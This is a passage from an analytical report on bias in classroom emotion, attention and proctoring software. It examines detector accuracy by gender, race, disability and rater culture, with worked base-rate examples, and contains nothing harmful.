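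The team also built a second detector, based on the game's logs, for moments when the camera missed a student's face. Together, the two detectors covered 98% of instances, but the log detector had a mean AUC of only 0.569, compared with 0.668 for the face detector. Students whose faces the camera often misses would therefore get readings more often, but mostly from the weaker detector.

#### Good transfer, unequal accuracy

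The researchers tested whether a detector trained on one group worked on another. Students reported their own gender. The researchers judged ethnicity from the videos, classing 57% of the students as Caucasian and putting everyone else into one group. Detectors transferred well, with a mean AUC of 0.722 across perceived ethnicity and 0.730 across gender. Without delight, which showed in large movements and was easy to detect, these averages would be about 0.68 and 0.69.

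Transfer is a different matter from equal accuracy, as the results for frustration show.

| Students tested | AUC for frustration, trained on same group | Trained on other group |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.612 | 0.621 |
| Boys | 0.683 | 0.700 |
| Perceived Caucasian | 0.620 | 0.626 |
| Perceived non-Caucasian | 0.692 | 0.673 |

Changing the group on which the detector was tested made a difference of 0.05 to 0.09, compared with no more than 0.02 for changing the training group. The detector was less accurate for girls whether it had learned from girls or from boys, so more training data from girls might not have helped. It was also less accurate for students the researchers saw as Caucasian, whereas the usual worry is that such software is less accurate for students of other races.

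These gaps may be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error, and if boys were observed in proportion to their numbers, only about 35 observations were of frustrated boys. An AUC calculated from so few cases could easily be off by 0.05. There were perhaps six observations of confused boys, which is too few for a useful estimate.

#### What base rates do to the comparison

Observers recorded frustration in 17.5% of their observations of girls and 7.4% of their observations of boys. The gap may reflect how frustrated the students felt, how openly they showed it or how observers judge girls and boys. Whatever the cause, the difference affects the results.

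Bosch and colleagues found that 2.8% of observations of students perceived as Caucasian showed confusion, compared with 1.5% for the other students. A confusion detector trained on the Caucasian group had an AUC of 0.766 on the other students, whereas one trained on those students themselves reached only 0.682. A group in which a state is common provides more examples of it for training, and the researchers attribute such unexpected results to these base rates rather than to appearance. This is plausible for confusion, but it does not explain why frustration was harder to detect in girls, who provided more examples of it.

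Base rates also change what a flag means, even if the detector works equally well for everyone. The main frustration detector had a hit rate of 58.8% and a false alarm rate of 37.4%. Applying those rates to both genders gives the following result for 1,000 observations of each:

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated, according to observers | 175 | 74 |
| Correct flags | 103 | 44 |
| False flags | 309 | 346 |
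| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 11% |

The software would flag girls and boys at nearly the same rate, although observers saw frustration more than twice as often in girls. Nine in ten flags on boys would be wrong. With an equal hit rate for both groups, the software would also miss 72 frustrated girls and 30 frustrated boys.

The detectors could also use gender directly, because FACET's estimate of each student's gender was among the 78 facial features. If frustration is more common among girls in the training data, a classifier can improve its average accuracy by flagging girls more readily. A calm girl would then be more likely to be wrongly flagged as frustrated than an equally calm boy. The paper does not report whether the frustration detector did this.

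### Evidence on skin tone in two other classrooms

In *Identifying and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Student Emotional Analysis*, Ashwin and Biswas (2024) report that emotion software misclassified students with darker skin more often, a less reassuring conclusion than that of Bosch and colleagues. They studied 41 students aged 10 to 12 who used a science program on laptops, and 12 students who acted out scientific processes while moving around a room.

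The paper does not give error rates by skin tone, so the size of the gap is unknown. About a quarter of the 53 students, roughly 13, were Black. Ashwin and Biswas write that they did not examine race, age and gender in depth and that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

The researchers' definition of an error is also a problem. They ran two programs, iMotions and HSEmotion, on the same video, and the programs gave different labels in 16.8% of cases. There were too many disagreements to check by hand, so the researchers used each program as the standard for judging the other. When the two disagree, at least one must be wrong, so frequent disagreement on dark-skinned faces is a warning sign. But if both programs mistake a student's concentration for anger, the researchers would count no error.

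Ashwin and Biswas also tried to reduce the bias by retraining a network. They gave one version information about sensitive characteristics such as race or gender along with the picture, and penalized another if its features could be used to predict those characteristics. Average precision rose from 68.3% to 70.4% with the first change and fell to 64.6% with the second. Adding altered copies of the training pictures, without either change, raised precision to 77%. The paper presents these gains as success in reducing bias, but it reports them by emotion rather than by group, and a network can become more accurate on average while the gap between groups stays the same or grows.

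The two studies can differ without either being wrong. Bosch and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on students from the same room, whereas iMotions and HSEmotion were trained mainly on other people's faces. Bosch and colleagues also grouped together all students they did not see as Caucasian, so averaging could hide poor results for dark-skinned students among those for lighter-skinned Asian or Latino students. They also dropped every instance without a usable face, which may have removed the dark and blurred pictures in which skin tone matters most. Neither study checked the software's readings of dark-skinned students against independent labels, so its accuracy for these students in classrooms remains an open question.

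### Can a face reveal an emotion at all?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University objects to inferring emotion from facial expressions alone. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review, she and four colleagues argued that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, often make that face for other reasons, and express emotions differently depending on the situation and culture. On this view, software can detect a scowl but cannot tell from the scowl alone that someone is angry. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports her argument that context matters, and gives the example of office doors in Beijing that opened when someone's lips formed a smile, whether or not the person was amused.

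In an experiment that Bosch and colleagues cite, people who pretended to be frustrated smiled in only 10% of cases, but people who really were frustrated smiled in 90%. A program trained on acted expressions would probably mistake many frustrated students for happy ones.

Suppose a tutoring program monitors 1,000 students, 50 of whom are confused, and that 30% of the confused students lower their brows, as do 10% of the others. Even if the software measures every brow correctly, it will find 15 lowered brows among the confused students and 95 among the rest, so only about 14% of the students with lowered brows are confused.

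Developers can reply that their detectors need only a pattern that holds for particular students doing a particular task, not expressions that mean the same thing in everyone. Bosch and colleagues' results support this. For new students playing the same game, AUCs ranged from 0.610 for boredom to 0.867 for delight, all better than chance. The detectors used combinations of movements, changes over time and whole-body motion, and the shared task supplied some of the context that Barrett considers missing.

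The reply is sound but establishes less than it seems to. The labels came from observers who could see the students' faces, so the detectors may partly have learned how faces influence observers rather than how students felt. "Better than chance" is also a low standard for acting on one student's reading. At the frustration detector's published rates, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. Barrett's objection is strongest when such a flag is treated as a fact about a student. The reply is most convincing when the software estimates how common frustration is in a class, or offers a hint that does no harm if wrong.

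If Barrett is right, software that recognises expressions equally accurately in every group can still be unfair. In the example above, suppose that students in one group are as likely as those in the other to lower their brows when confused, but twice as likely to do so when concentrating. Only 7% of the lowered brows in that group would then signal confusion, half the share in the other group, even though the software measured both groups' faces perfectly. The same problem arises for students whose faces move in unusual ways because of a disability.

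If the reply is right, a detector is valid only where someone has tested it. A pattern that predicts frustration for most students in a class may not predict it for a minority, and the average AUC can still be well above 0.5. Developers who rely on this reply need to show that the detector beats chance for each group of students, on the task the school will use it for.

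## Neurodivergent and disabled students

A disability can cause errors in learner-state software in two ways. Sometimes the sensor fails, as when an eye tracker cannot measure eyes that constantly move from side to side. At other times the sensor works, but the software interprets the behaviour incorrectly. For example, it might correctly detect that a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is fidgeting but wrongly conclude that she isn't listening.

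Researchers who use eye trackers usually report whose data they had to exclude, which gives some measured evidence of sensor failure. Claims that the software misreads students' behaviour more often rest on students' own accounts or on reasoning about how the software works.

### Eyes that a tracker cannot calibrate

Nystagmus makes a person's eyes move rhythmically and involuntarily. Calibrating an eye tracker requires the person to hold their gaze on a dot, but Rosengren, Nyström and colleagues (2019) explain in *A robust method for calibration of eye tracking data recorded during nystagmus* that this movement makes it uncertain where the person is looking. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy*, a study of people with a rare inherited eye condition, notes that the tracker may record the edge of the eye's swing as a result, instead of its average position.

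Suppose a student's eyes swing 2 degrees to either side of a dot, and the tracker takes its reading at the right-hand edge of the swing. It treats that eye position as "looking at the dot", so it later places her gaze 2 degrees too far to the left, or about 2 cm on a screen 60 cm away. If it takes its reading at a different point in the swing for each dot, the error also varies across the screen.

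Researchers can calibrate eye trackers for people with nystagmus, but it takes extra effort. In *Eye movements elevate crowding in idiopathic infantile nystagmus syndrome*, several participants could not complete the tracker's built-in calibration routine. The team first calibrated the tracker on someone with typical vision to get an approximate map. Each participant with nystagmus then looked at a series of circles, each for five seconds, while an examiner watched the recording. Rosengren and colleagues proposed a method that fits all the calibration dots together and corrects outliers, so that one bad reading has less influence. A student using a webcam at home has no examiner, and her software may not use a method like Rosengren's.

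Researchers also have to choose which part of the swing counts as looking. Some use the average position, while others look for foveations, brief moments when the eye slows down and the target falls on the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. *An automated segmentation approach to calibrating infantile nystagmus waveforms* automates the search for foveations, but the team excluded 6 of its 18 recruits, mostly because they had other kinds of nystagmus. Four of the six had forms without foveations, and a fifth had nystagmus only when looking to the right. A vendor's claim that its tracker "supports nystagmus" may therefore be true for only some of the students who have it.

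Strabismus, in which the two eyes point in different directions, can also make calibration fail. *Gaze, visual, myoelectric, and inertial data of grasps for intelligent prosthetics* describes a participant with strabismus whose eye-tracking glasses fell back on a default calibration. About half of that participant's gaze samples were invalid. Another participant lost about 30%, probably because of the physiology of their eyes. Two cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that a device may keep producing readings after calibration has failed, so a product should warn whoever uses the data.

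### Movement and lost readings

Calibration is also harder for some children with cerebral palsy, a group of disorders that affect movement and posture. *Assessment of Gaze Fixations and Shifts in Children with Cerebral Palsy* compares its own success rate with rates from earlier studies of other children:

| Children | Successful calibrations |
|---|---|
| With cerebral palsy | 84.6% |
| With an intellectual disability | 83% |
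| With Down syndrome | 88% |
| Typically developing | 92–100% |

The groups were not matched, so differences in age or equipment may account for part of the gap. Among the children with cerebral palsy, success was not related to how limited their movement was, so a school would have to try the tracker with a child to find out whether it worked for her. The study calls calibration an "entry barrier" and notes that it is tempting to take a failed calibration as a sign that a child cannot hold her gaze on a target.

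Eye tracking has worked better in some studies. *Insights from Eye-Tracking Technology in Infants*, a review of research on infants with or at risk of a motor disability, cites one study in which 94% of calibrations succeeded and another in which children who used an eye tracker to control a computer improved from about 80% accuracy to 100% over time. But those children were learning to use the tracker as a tool, and a student who first encounters gaze tracking on the day of an exam has had no such practice.

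Other studies show the same problem in the participants they excluded. *Obstacle Avoidance, Visual Detection Performance, and Eye-Scanning Behavior of Glaucoma Patients* used a camera-based eye tracker with 35 participants in a driving simulator and excluded the eye data of eight, seven of whom had glaucoma. *Face processing and exploration of social signals in Prader-Willi syndrome* excluded 12 people with the syndrome, a genetic condition, because calibration failed, their glasses hid the corneal reflection, or the tracker recorded fewer than half of their gaze points.

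Two studies of walking used headsets to track the gaze of children with developmental coordination disorder, which makes coordinated movement difficult. *Children With Developmental Coordination Disorder Exhibit Greater Stepping Error* excluded the gaze data of five children with the disorder. *Children With Developmental Coordination Disorder Show Altered Visuomotor Control During Stair Negotiation* excluded the gaze data of four children with the disorder and omitted two children without it from part of the analysis. Headsets slip when children climb stairs, so these figures do not apply to students sitting at desks. But a school, unlike a research team, cannot exclude children because its tracker doesn't work on them.

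In *No Effects of Auditory and Visual White Noise on Oculomotor Control*, the eye tracker's average error for the right eye was 0.62 degrees for children with ADHD and 0.58 degrees for the others, and neither accuracy nor precision differed significantly between the groups. The amount of lost data did differ significantly, but it averaged less than 5% across all the children. Lost data includes blinks and moments when a child looks outside the tracker's range, so the difference may come from behaviour as well as the optics. A program that labels these gaps "inattentive" turns a small difference in missing data into a difference in attention scores.

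### Eyelids, facial palsy and equipment

The way software measures faces could cause errors for students with conditions that change the face. Drowsiness-detection software often divides the gap between the eyelids by the width of the eye. For an eye 30 mm wide with a gap of 10 mm, the ratio is 0.33. If ptosis, a drooping upper eyelid, narrows the gap to 6 mm, the ratio falls to 0.2. A program that classifies any ratio below 0.25 as a closing eye would record a student with this eyelid gap as sleepy all day.

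Facial palsy weakens the muscles on one side of the face. If a program averages how far the two corners of the mouth rise, a smile that lifts only one corner, by 8 mm, counts as a rise of 4 mm. The student's face may also be uneven at rest, which the program could misclassify as a permanent half-smile. Software trained almost entirely on symmetrical faces may misplace facial landmarks. A headrest or breathing tube can cover some landmarks, and involuntary movements can blur them.

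These examples are inferences with invented numbers, so they do not give error rates. Measuring those rates would require video of people with each condition and their own reports of what they were feeling.

### Behaviour that the rule misreads

Some autistic people find it easier to listen when they look away from the speaker. If a student looks at the wall for this reason during a video lecture, software that correctly detects that her eyes are off the screen would be wrong to conclude that she has stopped listening. A student with tics may jerk her head or blink hard many times an hour while paying full attention.

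*Stakeholder consensus for decision making in eye-gaze control technology* explains that some people with cerebral palsy operate computers and speech devices with their eyes. A student using one of these devices may look at a button for a second to press it. A detector that treats every long look as interest, or every quick return to the menu as distraction, misinterprets these commands. According to the same study, speech and motor difficulties can also lead people to underestimate a child's abilities and offer her fewer chances to learn. A low engagement score could reinforce that mistake.

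For *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Disclosing ADHD to AI-based Educational Technologies*, Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen (2025) interviewed 20 students with ADHD at universities in German-speaking Switzerland. Among other things, they asked about a hypothetical early warning system that uses clicks, time spent online and earlier grades to predict who will need help. Twelve students thought its predictions could be inaccurate. Six of the 20 mentioned characteristics of ADHD that might distort them, such as starting to study late in the semester or needing to move while learning. One student, who does everything at the last second, expected many warnings that would only add to her stress. The students were predicting how a hypothetical system without a camera would treat them, so the interviews are evidence of plausible errors but not of how often they happen.

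Two related studies do not supply the missing measurements. Hutt and colleagues found slightly weaker results for people once treated for a neurological problem, but these results do not isolate ADHD or autism. A 2025 conference paper by HaeJin Lee, Belitz, Nasiar and Bosch appears on the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *HaeJin Lee* page. According to its title, the paper uses explainable AI ("XAI"), meaning methods for finding out which inputs drive a model's output, to reveal the causes of ADHD bias in software that predicts students' performance. Cameras that sense attention perform a different task, and a model can be biased in one of these tasks without being biased in the other.

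A direct test would be to record students with and without ADHD in the same lecture and ask them at intervals whether they were paying attention. Beforehand, the students would look at dots in known positions to check whether the software estimated gaze equally accurately for both groups. If it did, but still wrongly flagged students with ADHD as inattentive more often, the likely cause would be the rule it uses to infer attention from gaze.

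### Proctoring flags and accommodations

The essay *Toward Abolishing Online Proctoring* quotes Bea, a student at Tarrant County College who has trichotillomania, a compulsion to pull out one's own hair. Anxiety triggers it. Exam proctoring software flagged her for moving and for obscuring her eyes. The camera had correctly detected her hand near her face, but she then had to explain her condition to her professor, which she called "nightmarish". The essay also mentions diabetic students who are afraid to check their blood sugar or eat a snack in case it looks suspicious.

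An essay in Hybrid Pedagogy argues that many settings in proctoring software will flag disabled students by default. Leaving the camera's view counts against students who need the toilet often, and eye tracking may flag students who are blind or autistic or who have nystagmus. Reading a question aloud can also trigger a flag, as can the restlessness associated with ADHD. The identity check requires students to hold a card still in front of the camera, which may prevent some from starting the exam. The essay bases its argument on how the products work and gives no counts of flags.

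University accommodations help a student who is flagged only if they change the software's settings or how a person reviews the result, and extra time changes neither. If a student's tics trigger one flag every ten minutes, she would collect 6 flags in a one-hour exam and 9 if the university gave her 90 minutes. If the software ranks students by total flags, the extra time would move her up the ranking.

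Permission to take breaks is more useful, provided the instructor who sees "missing from frame" knows the student has permission. The Hybrid Pedagogy essay accepts that universities sometimes accommodate breaks, but objects that the default settings still treat other differences as threats. It advises instructors to tell students about the settings and the identity check well in advance. It also advises them to promise to ignore any flag for behaviour that the syllabus does not describe, which would have helped Bea if her professor had done so.

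According to Pierrès and colleagues, the evidence is inconclusive on whether even ordinary accommodations, such as extra time or a quiet room, help students with ADHD. A university therefore shouldn't assume that existing accommodations protect a student from the software's errors.

### A separate model for diagnosed students

If a single rule for all students misreads those with ADHD, a developer could train a separate model for them or give them a higher threshold. *Mitigating Biases in Student Performance Prediction via Attention-Based Personalized Federated Learning* (2022) takes a similar approach to predicting grades from online activity, customising a model for each demographic group. Applying this to disability requires identifying which students have which condition.

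Many students would not want to provide that information. Pierrès and colleagues interviewed 20 students with ADHD. Thirteen would tell an early warning system about their ADHD, mostly in the hope of better predictions or help, and seven would not. Fourteen would tell an AI tutor. Students who had already told their university were more willing to tell either system. Seven students had strong concerns that lecturers, if given access, would stereotype students whom the system identified, which could lead to unfair grades.

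One interviewee said that lecturers at their university learn which accommodations a student has, but not the condition behind them. Software could likewise store "use the higher threshold" without a reason. This protects students only if people with various conditions use the same setting, because a setting used only for ADHD would reveal the diagnosis.

Other students have no diagnosis to disclose. *Assessing machine learning for fair prediction of ADHD in school pupils*, a study of 56,258 pupils in South London, notes that ADHD often goes unrecognised and untreated. Thirteen of the Swiss interviewees learned they had ADHD only after they turned 18, so a separate threshold for diagnosed pupils would not have helped them at school. Access to diagnosis is also unequal, so an adjustment that depends on a diagnosis favours families who can get an assessment.

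Suppose 50 of a university's students have ADHD and half of them have a diagnosis. If 65% of the diagnosed students disclose their diagnosis, the same share as in the interviews, the separate threshold would apply to about 16 of the 50 and the general one to the other 34.

The new threshold may be wrong even for those 16 students. NIH's project summary *Parsing Neurobiological Bases of Heterogeneity in ADHD* calls ADHD "highly heterogeneous". If half of the students with ADHD move more when they concentrate and half move less, movement may not predict attention in a model trained on all of them, although it does for each student separately. A school would also have trouble checking whether the separate model had helped. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, warn that current ways of measuring group bias in educational software are often unreliable, and 16 students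 is a very small sample.

### Personal baselines

Software can instead compare each student with her own usual behaviour, which requires no diagnosis. It records her for a while, then expresses each new reading as a distance from her average:

personal score = (current reading − her average) / her standard deviation

In a hypothetical class, movement scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 4. A general rule flags anyone who scores above 16, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. One student with ADHD averages 18, also with a standard deviation of 4. If her scores follow a bell curve, the general rule flags her in 69% of minutes, or about 35 minutes of a 50-minute lecture. A rule based on her own average and standard deviation would flag her only above 24, which happens in about 7% of minutes, or three or four per lecture.

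The same method could help the student with ptosis. If her usual eyelid ratio is 0.2, the software would check for drops below that instead of marking her as sleepy all day.

But a personal baseline makes flags rarer without necessarily making them more accurate. If the student in the example moves most when she is concentrating hardest, the new rule flags her three or four most attentive minutes. To avoid this, the software would have to learn how her movement relates to her attention, for instance by asking her from time to time whether her mind has wandered. Twenty questions might already annoy her, and if her mind wanders 30% of the time, they would produce only about six examples of mind-wandering, too few to train a model.

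A baseline can also hide a lasting problem. If a student is lost in every lecture, her "normal" is a high level of confusion, so the software would flag her only when she was even more confused than usual. Changes in sleep or medication could make the baseline out of date. A student whose behaviour varies widely has a large standard deviation, so the software might hardly ever flag her. A baseline also doesn't help when the sensor has failed, because a tracker that loses half of a student's gaze points can calculate her average only from the other half.

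Privacy is a further objection to storing personal baselines. PsyPost's *AI model predicts adult ADHD using virtual reality and eye movement data* describes a model that combines eye tracking, head movements, brain recordings, self-reports and performance on an attention task. A school that stores baselines may hold two or three of these kinds of data. Webcam data is cruder and the school has no brain recordings, so its predictions would probably be less accurate, but they could still reveal ADHD in a student who had chosen not to disclose it. Pierrès and colleagues also note that a system may be able to deduce a disability from someone's use of assistive technology. Keeping the baseline on the student's own device and deleting it at the end of the course would reduce this risk.

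### Opting out

Students who opt out avoid the software's errors without having to disclose anything or wait for a developer to fix a model. The Hybrid Pedagogy essay urges instructors to offer this choice where they can, and eight of the Swiss interviewees said that receiving a prediction and following its advice should be voluntary. If the tracker cannot calibrate to a student's eyes, switching off gaze tracking is better than collecting meaningless readings.

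What a student loses by opting out depends on what the software does. If it monitors exams, she avoids false accusations and loses nothing, as long as she can take the exam another way at the same time and for the same credit. If it tutors, she may lose hints that other students get automatically. A help button replaces some of these hints, but seven of the interviewees valued unrequested help because some students don't realise they are struggling or are too shy to say so. Teachers could reach those students by checking on everyone who has opted out.

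Opting out can also reveal a disability that a student wanted to keep private. If only disabled students opt out, the teacher can identify them by the empty rows on the screen. Opting out protects privacy better when it is open to everyone, requires no reason and is common enough that an empty row reveals little about a student. Having the software off by default, so that students opt in, would help.

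*Toward Abolishing Online Proctoring* rejects reform as a middle ground. On that view, an opt-out leaves each student to protect herself from a system that her university could stop using. The argument is strong for exam surveillance, from which students gain little, but weaker for a tutoring program that some disabled students find useful, because abolishing it would also take away their choice to use it.

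The interviewees were more positive about universities using early warning systems to find problems in courses instead of singling out students. Attention software could do the same by reporting only class totals. Misread students would still distort the totals. In a class of 30, two attentive students whom the software always reads as inattentive would lower the reported attention rate by almost 7 percentage points. But the software would not name those students to the teacher.

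## Human ratings, culture and language

Learner-state predictors learn from labels that people supply. If raters misjudge some students' emotions more often than other students', the software can learn their mistakes, even if the camera works well. The same risk applies to log-based detectors, because researchers often train them on the same kinds of label.

### Observers, video raters and the students themselves

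Many studies of students' emotions use the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP), a procedure for observing a class. In *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual*, Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo explain that an observer looks at one student at a time, in a fixed order, and records the first behaviour and the first emotional state she sees. She has up to 20 seconds to decide, and considers the student's posture, speech, screen and interactions with classmates as well as the face. If she cannot tell, or the state is not on her list, she enters a question mark.

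Training usually takes a day or two in a classroom. It ends with a test in which the trainee and a certified observer code the same students at the same moments, preferably at least 60 times. The trainee passes with a kappa of 0.6.

That standard allows a lot of disagreement about the rarer states. Suppose both observers record concentration 80% of the time and each of four other states 5% of the time. They would agree on 65% of observations by chance, so a kappa of 0.6 means that they agree on 86%. They disagree on 14 observations in every 100, although each records boredom, confusion, frustration or delight in only 20. The test also discards any observation that either observer marked with a question mark, so it leaves out the students who were hardest to read.

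Kappa measures whether two observers agree, not whether they are right. If both tend to mistake a quiet girl for a bored one, they will agree about her and pass the kappa check. Ocumpaugh and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists for emotional states.

Other researchers film the students and have raters label the video later. The raters can replay a moment that is hard to judge, but they see only what the camera recorded.

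Students can also report their own feelings. They have information that nobody else has, but they may not notice that they are frustrated, or may not want to admit it. Frequent questions interrupt the work that researchers are studying.

These methods can produce very different results for the same class. In *Says Who?*, by Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, 124 middle-school students played Crystal Island, a science mystery game. Two BROMP observers made 1,716 observations, and the students gave 547 answers to text messages from a game character asking how they felt. The observers recorded concentration more than 80% of the time and boredom about 5%. The students said they were focused in 28.9% of their answers and bored in 31.7%.

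Some of that gap comes from timing, because most of the questions appeared at set milestones in the game, while the observers watched students in turn. But a bored student can also keep working, and an observer will probably see concentration.

The researchers trained one set of detectors on students' self-reports and another on observers' labels, then ran both on the same 20-second clips. The two boredom detectors barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.09. The self-report boredom detector agreed more with the observer-based confusion detector (0.17). Both boredom detectors still measured something relevant, since students with higher scores from the self-report one had less confidence in their own abilities, and students with higher scores from the observer-based one learned less from the game. So two products marketed as boredom detectors could flag different students, and a school would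 need to know where the labels came from to interpret either product's results.

### How a rater's bias escapes the test

Suppose raters watch 100 clips of students from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 20 students are frustrated and 80 are concentrating, and 16 of the 80 scowl as they concentrate. People often scowl when they concentrate, and the BROMP manual warns new observers about this. The raters judge everyone in group A correctly, but in group B they mistake the 16 scowls for frustration.

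A developer trains a model on these labels. If the video contains anything that distinguishes the groups, such as skin tone, the model can learn that a scowl means frustration in group B but not in group A. The developer then tests it on new clips with the same mix of students, labelled by the same raters:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clips the raters label "frustrated" | 20 | 36 |
| Clips the model flags | 20 | 36 |
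| Hit rate, judged by the labels | 100% | 100% |
| False alarm rate, judged by the labels | 0% | 0% |
| False alarm rate, judged by what students felt | 0% | 20% |

The model looks perfect for both groups, so comparing its accuracy by group doesn't reveal that it wrongly flags a fifth of the concentrating students in group B. A better model that flagged only the 20 frustrated students in group B would have a hit rate of 56% on this test, so a developer choosing between the two models by score would reject it.

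Hiding the students' group from the model would not fully solve the problem. Given 32 similar scowls, half of them labelled as frustration, the model might give them all a middling score, which would move some of the errors to group A.

Baker and Hawn call this kind of fault measurement bias. In their example, a model that predicts school violence is trained on records from a school that documents and punishes violent behaviour by students of one race but not the same behaviour by students of another.

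Finding such a bias requires a second source of evidence that does not share it. Chen and Joo used muscle movements as that evidence, comparing the "happy" and "angry" labels on pictures of men and women whose faces showed the same movements. They concluded that several widely used collections contain systematic annotation bias. They focused on gender because psychologists have closely studied how it affects people's perception of expressions. They also analysed age and race, but most of the collections contain mainly younger and White people. The method also depends on measuring the movements equally well in each group, which software does not always do.

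### Prospective teachers and Black children's faces

The best-known evidence that adults misread some schoolchildren's emotions more than others' comes from a 2020 study by Amy Halberstadt, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and her colleagues. NC State's *Future Teachers More Likely to View Black Children as Angry* reports that the researchers showed 178 prospective teachers 72 short clips of child actors, split evenly between Black and White children and between boys and girls, and asked which of six emotions each child was expressing. Of the participants, 89% were women and 70% were White.

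Experts had trained the children to make particular muscle movements, such as raising the eyebrows and widening the eyes for surprise. The researchers explain in The Conversation that this was to rule out the possibility that the Black children had made more angry faces. The researchers also checked each clip for traces of anger in the other expressions.

Participants were 1.36 times as likely to mistakenly see anger in a clip of a Black child as in a clip of a White child. The ratio was 1.16 for boys and 1.74 for girls.

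The researchers also measured each participant's racial bias with a questionnaire and a test of unconscious associations. People with higher bias scores were no more likely than others to mistakenly see anger in Black children, but they were less likely to mistakenly see it in White children. A developer who used such tests to screen raters might therefore narrow the racial gap in errors without reducing the errors about Black children.

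The study provides evidence of bias in human judgement, but it did not test any software, so its ratios are not error rates for any product. Education Week (2020) notes that the study also did not try to link the bias to school discipline. A learner-state predictor would acquire this bias only if the people who labelled its training data shared it and the model learned it from them.

Another difference is that BROMP observers see the whole classroom, while these participants judged short clips without any context. Seeing the classroom may help an observer correct a first impression, but it may also introduce another bias, because she judges behaviour as well as faces. In an earlier study by Halberstadt's team, which NC State also reported, prospective teachers rated Black boys' behaviour at 3.37 on a five-point scale of hostility and White boys' at 2.12. Halberstadt called those results preliminary.

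*Masking our emotions* (Li, Rawal and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern among 116 other adults, who were recruited online. Participants saw photographs of adult actors for one second each, some with medical masks added. They wrongly chose "anger" more often for White actors than for Black ones. They were also worse at recognising anger on Black faces, though they rated it as more intense.

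The two studies differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. Halberstadt's participants were mostly women training to teach in the south-eastern United States and watched videos of children, while Li and colleagues recruited mostly men and showed them still pictures of adults. The study of prospective teachers is more relevant to school software. But because the results conflict, a developer cannot assume which way raters are biased and correct the labels for it, and needs to test the raters who labelled the data.

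### Raters from two countries

Culture affects which states observers look for. When Ocumpaugh and colleagues adapted BROMP for India, they learned from local researchers that people there consider it inappropriate to express frustration, so Indian observers record contempt instead. An American detector used in India would report frustration, a state for which local observers have no category.

The protocol's developers recommend that observers come from a similar background to the students. In a new country, the first observers to qualify must be local researchers, and outsiders often fail the agreement test for emotions. When the manual appeared, only three people had qualified for a country other than their own. Certification is now available in seven countries, including China, India and Norway, according to the Penn Center for Learning Analytics.

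In *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States* (2019), Okur, Aslan and colleagues measured how much the raters' country matters. The paper is a short version of *Role of Socio-cultural Differences in Labeling Students’ Affective States* (2018). Five American and five Turkish experts watched the same 14 hours of recordings of ten ninth-grade students in Turkey and labelled the students' emotional states as satisfied, bored or confused. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters.

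| Experts compared | All experts | The three who agreed best in each country |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with one another | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Turks with one another | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Both countries together | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Choosing the most consistent raters raised agreement within each country but hardly changed agreement between the two countries. This suggests that the experts from each country applied different standards, since careless labelling alone would also have lowered agreement within each country.

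The researchers then trained separate detectors on each country's majority labels. The camera-based versions had these F1 scores:

| Activity | State | American labels | Turkish labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching lessons | Satisfied | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Watching lessons | Bored | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Answering questions | Satisfied | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Answering questions | Confused | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The higher F1 score for boredom with the Turkish labels does not necessarily mean the detector was much better, because F1 rises when a state is common. The overall score for lessons with Turkish labels was 0.77. If that is an average weighted by how often each label occurred, the Turkish experts called the students bored about 80% of the time. A program that always answered "bored" would then score 0.89, higher than the trained detector. The scores do show that the same students, filmed by the same cameras,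 can get different readings depending on who labelled the data.

The Turkish experts agreed with one another more than the Americans did, but the study cannot show that they were right. They may have agreed more because they understood the students better, or because they were more consistent raters in general. To separate these explanations, both groups would also have had to label American students.

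Reyes, Segal and Moulson (2018), in *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization on adults’ recognition*, asked South Asian and White adults living around Toronto to identify expressions on faces of both races. Neither group had an advantage with faces of its own race, and both did better on South Asian faces. The expressions were posed and the participants were not judging students, but the result suggests that matching raters to students by race alone may not help when both groups live in the same city. Familiarity with how particular students behave in class may matter more.

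### Detectors moved between schools

Differences between students can also cause problems within one country. In 2014 Ocumpaugh and colleagues studied emotion detectors for urban, suburban and rural students, using labels from classroom observers. The detectors did not transfer well from one kind of school to another. A single detector trained on data from all three groups did worse for each group than separate detectors did.

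Training a detector on more data can make it worse for everyone. Suppose that in one school, 80% of long pauses before an answer come from bored students, because the others work quickly on screen. In a second school, students work problems out on paper, and only 20% of long pauses come from bored students. Long pauses can help a detector trained on either school alone distinguish bored students from others. But if a combined detector is trained on equal numbers of long pauses from each school, half of those pauses come from bored students. If students are also bored half the time overall, long pauses don't help the combined detector identify boredom.

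Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) found more encouraging results in a much larger study, which used a year of activity logs from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform. They grouped the students by demographic features and by how they typically used the platform. Models trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and training a separate model for each group helped only slightly.

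The amount of data may explain some of the difference. With enough examples, a model can learn that a pause before a correct answer means something different from a pause before a request for a hint. The students on a single platform may also have used it in more similar ways. Neither result guarantees that a detector will work in a school where nobody has tested it. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports that a log-based confusion detector had an AUC of 0.55 for West African students and 0.66 for others.

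A developer can collect some labels at the new school and add them to the old data. Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning*, with methods in which the program selects which moments people label next. Whether the old data helped depended on the selection method and on whether the new school was urban or suburban.

### Reading, listening and speaking in a second language

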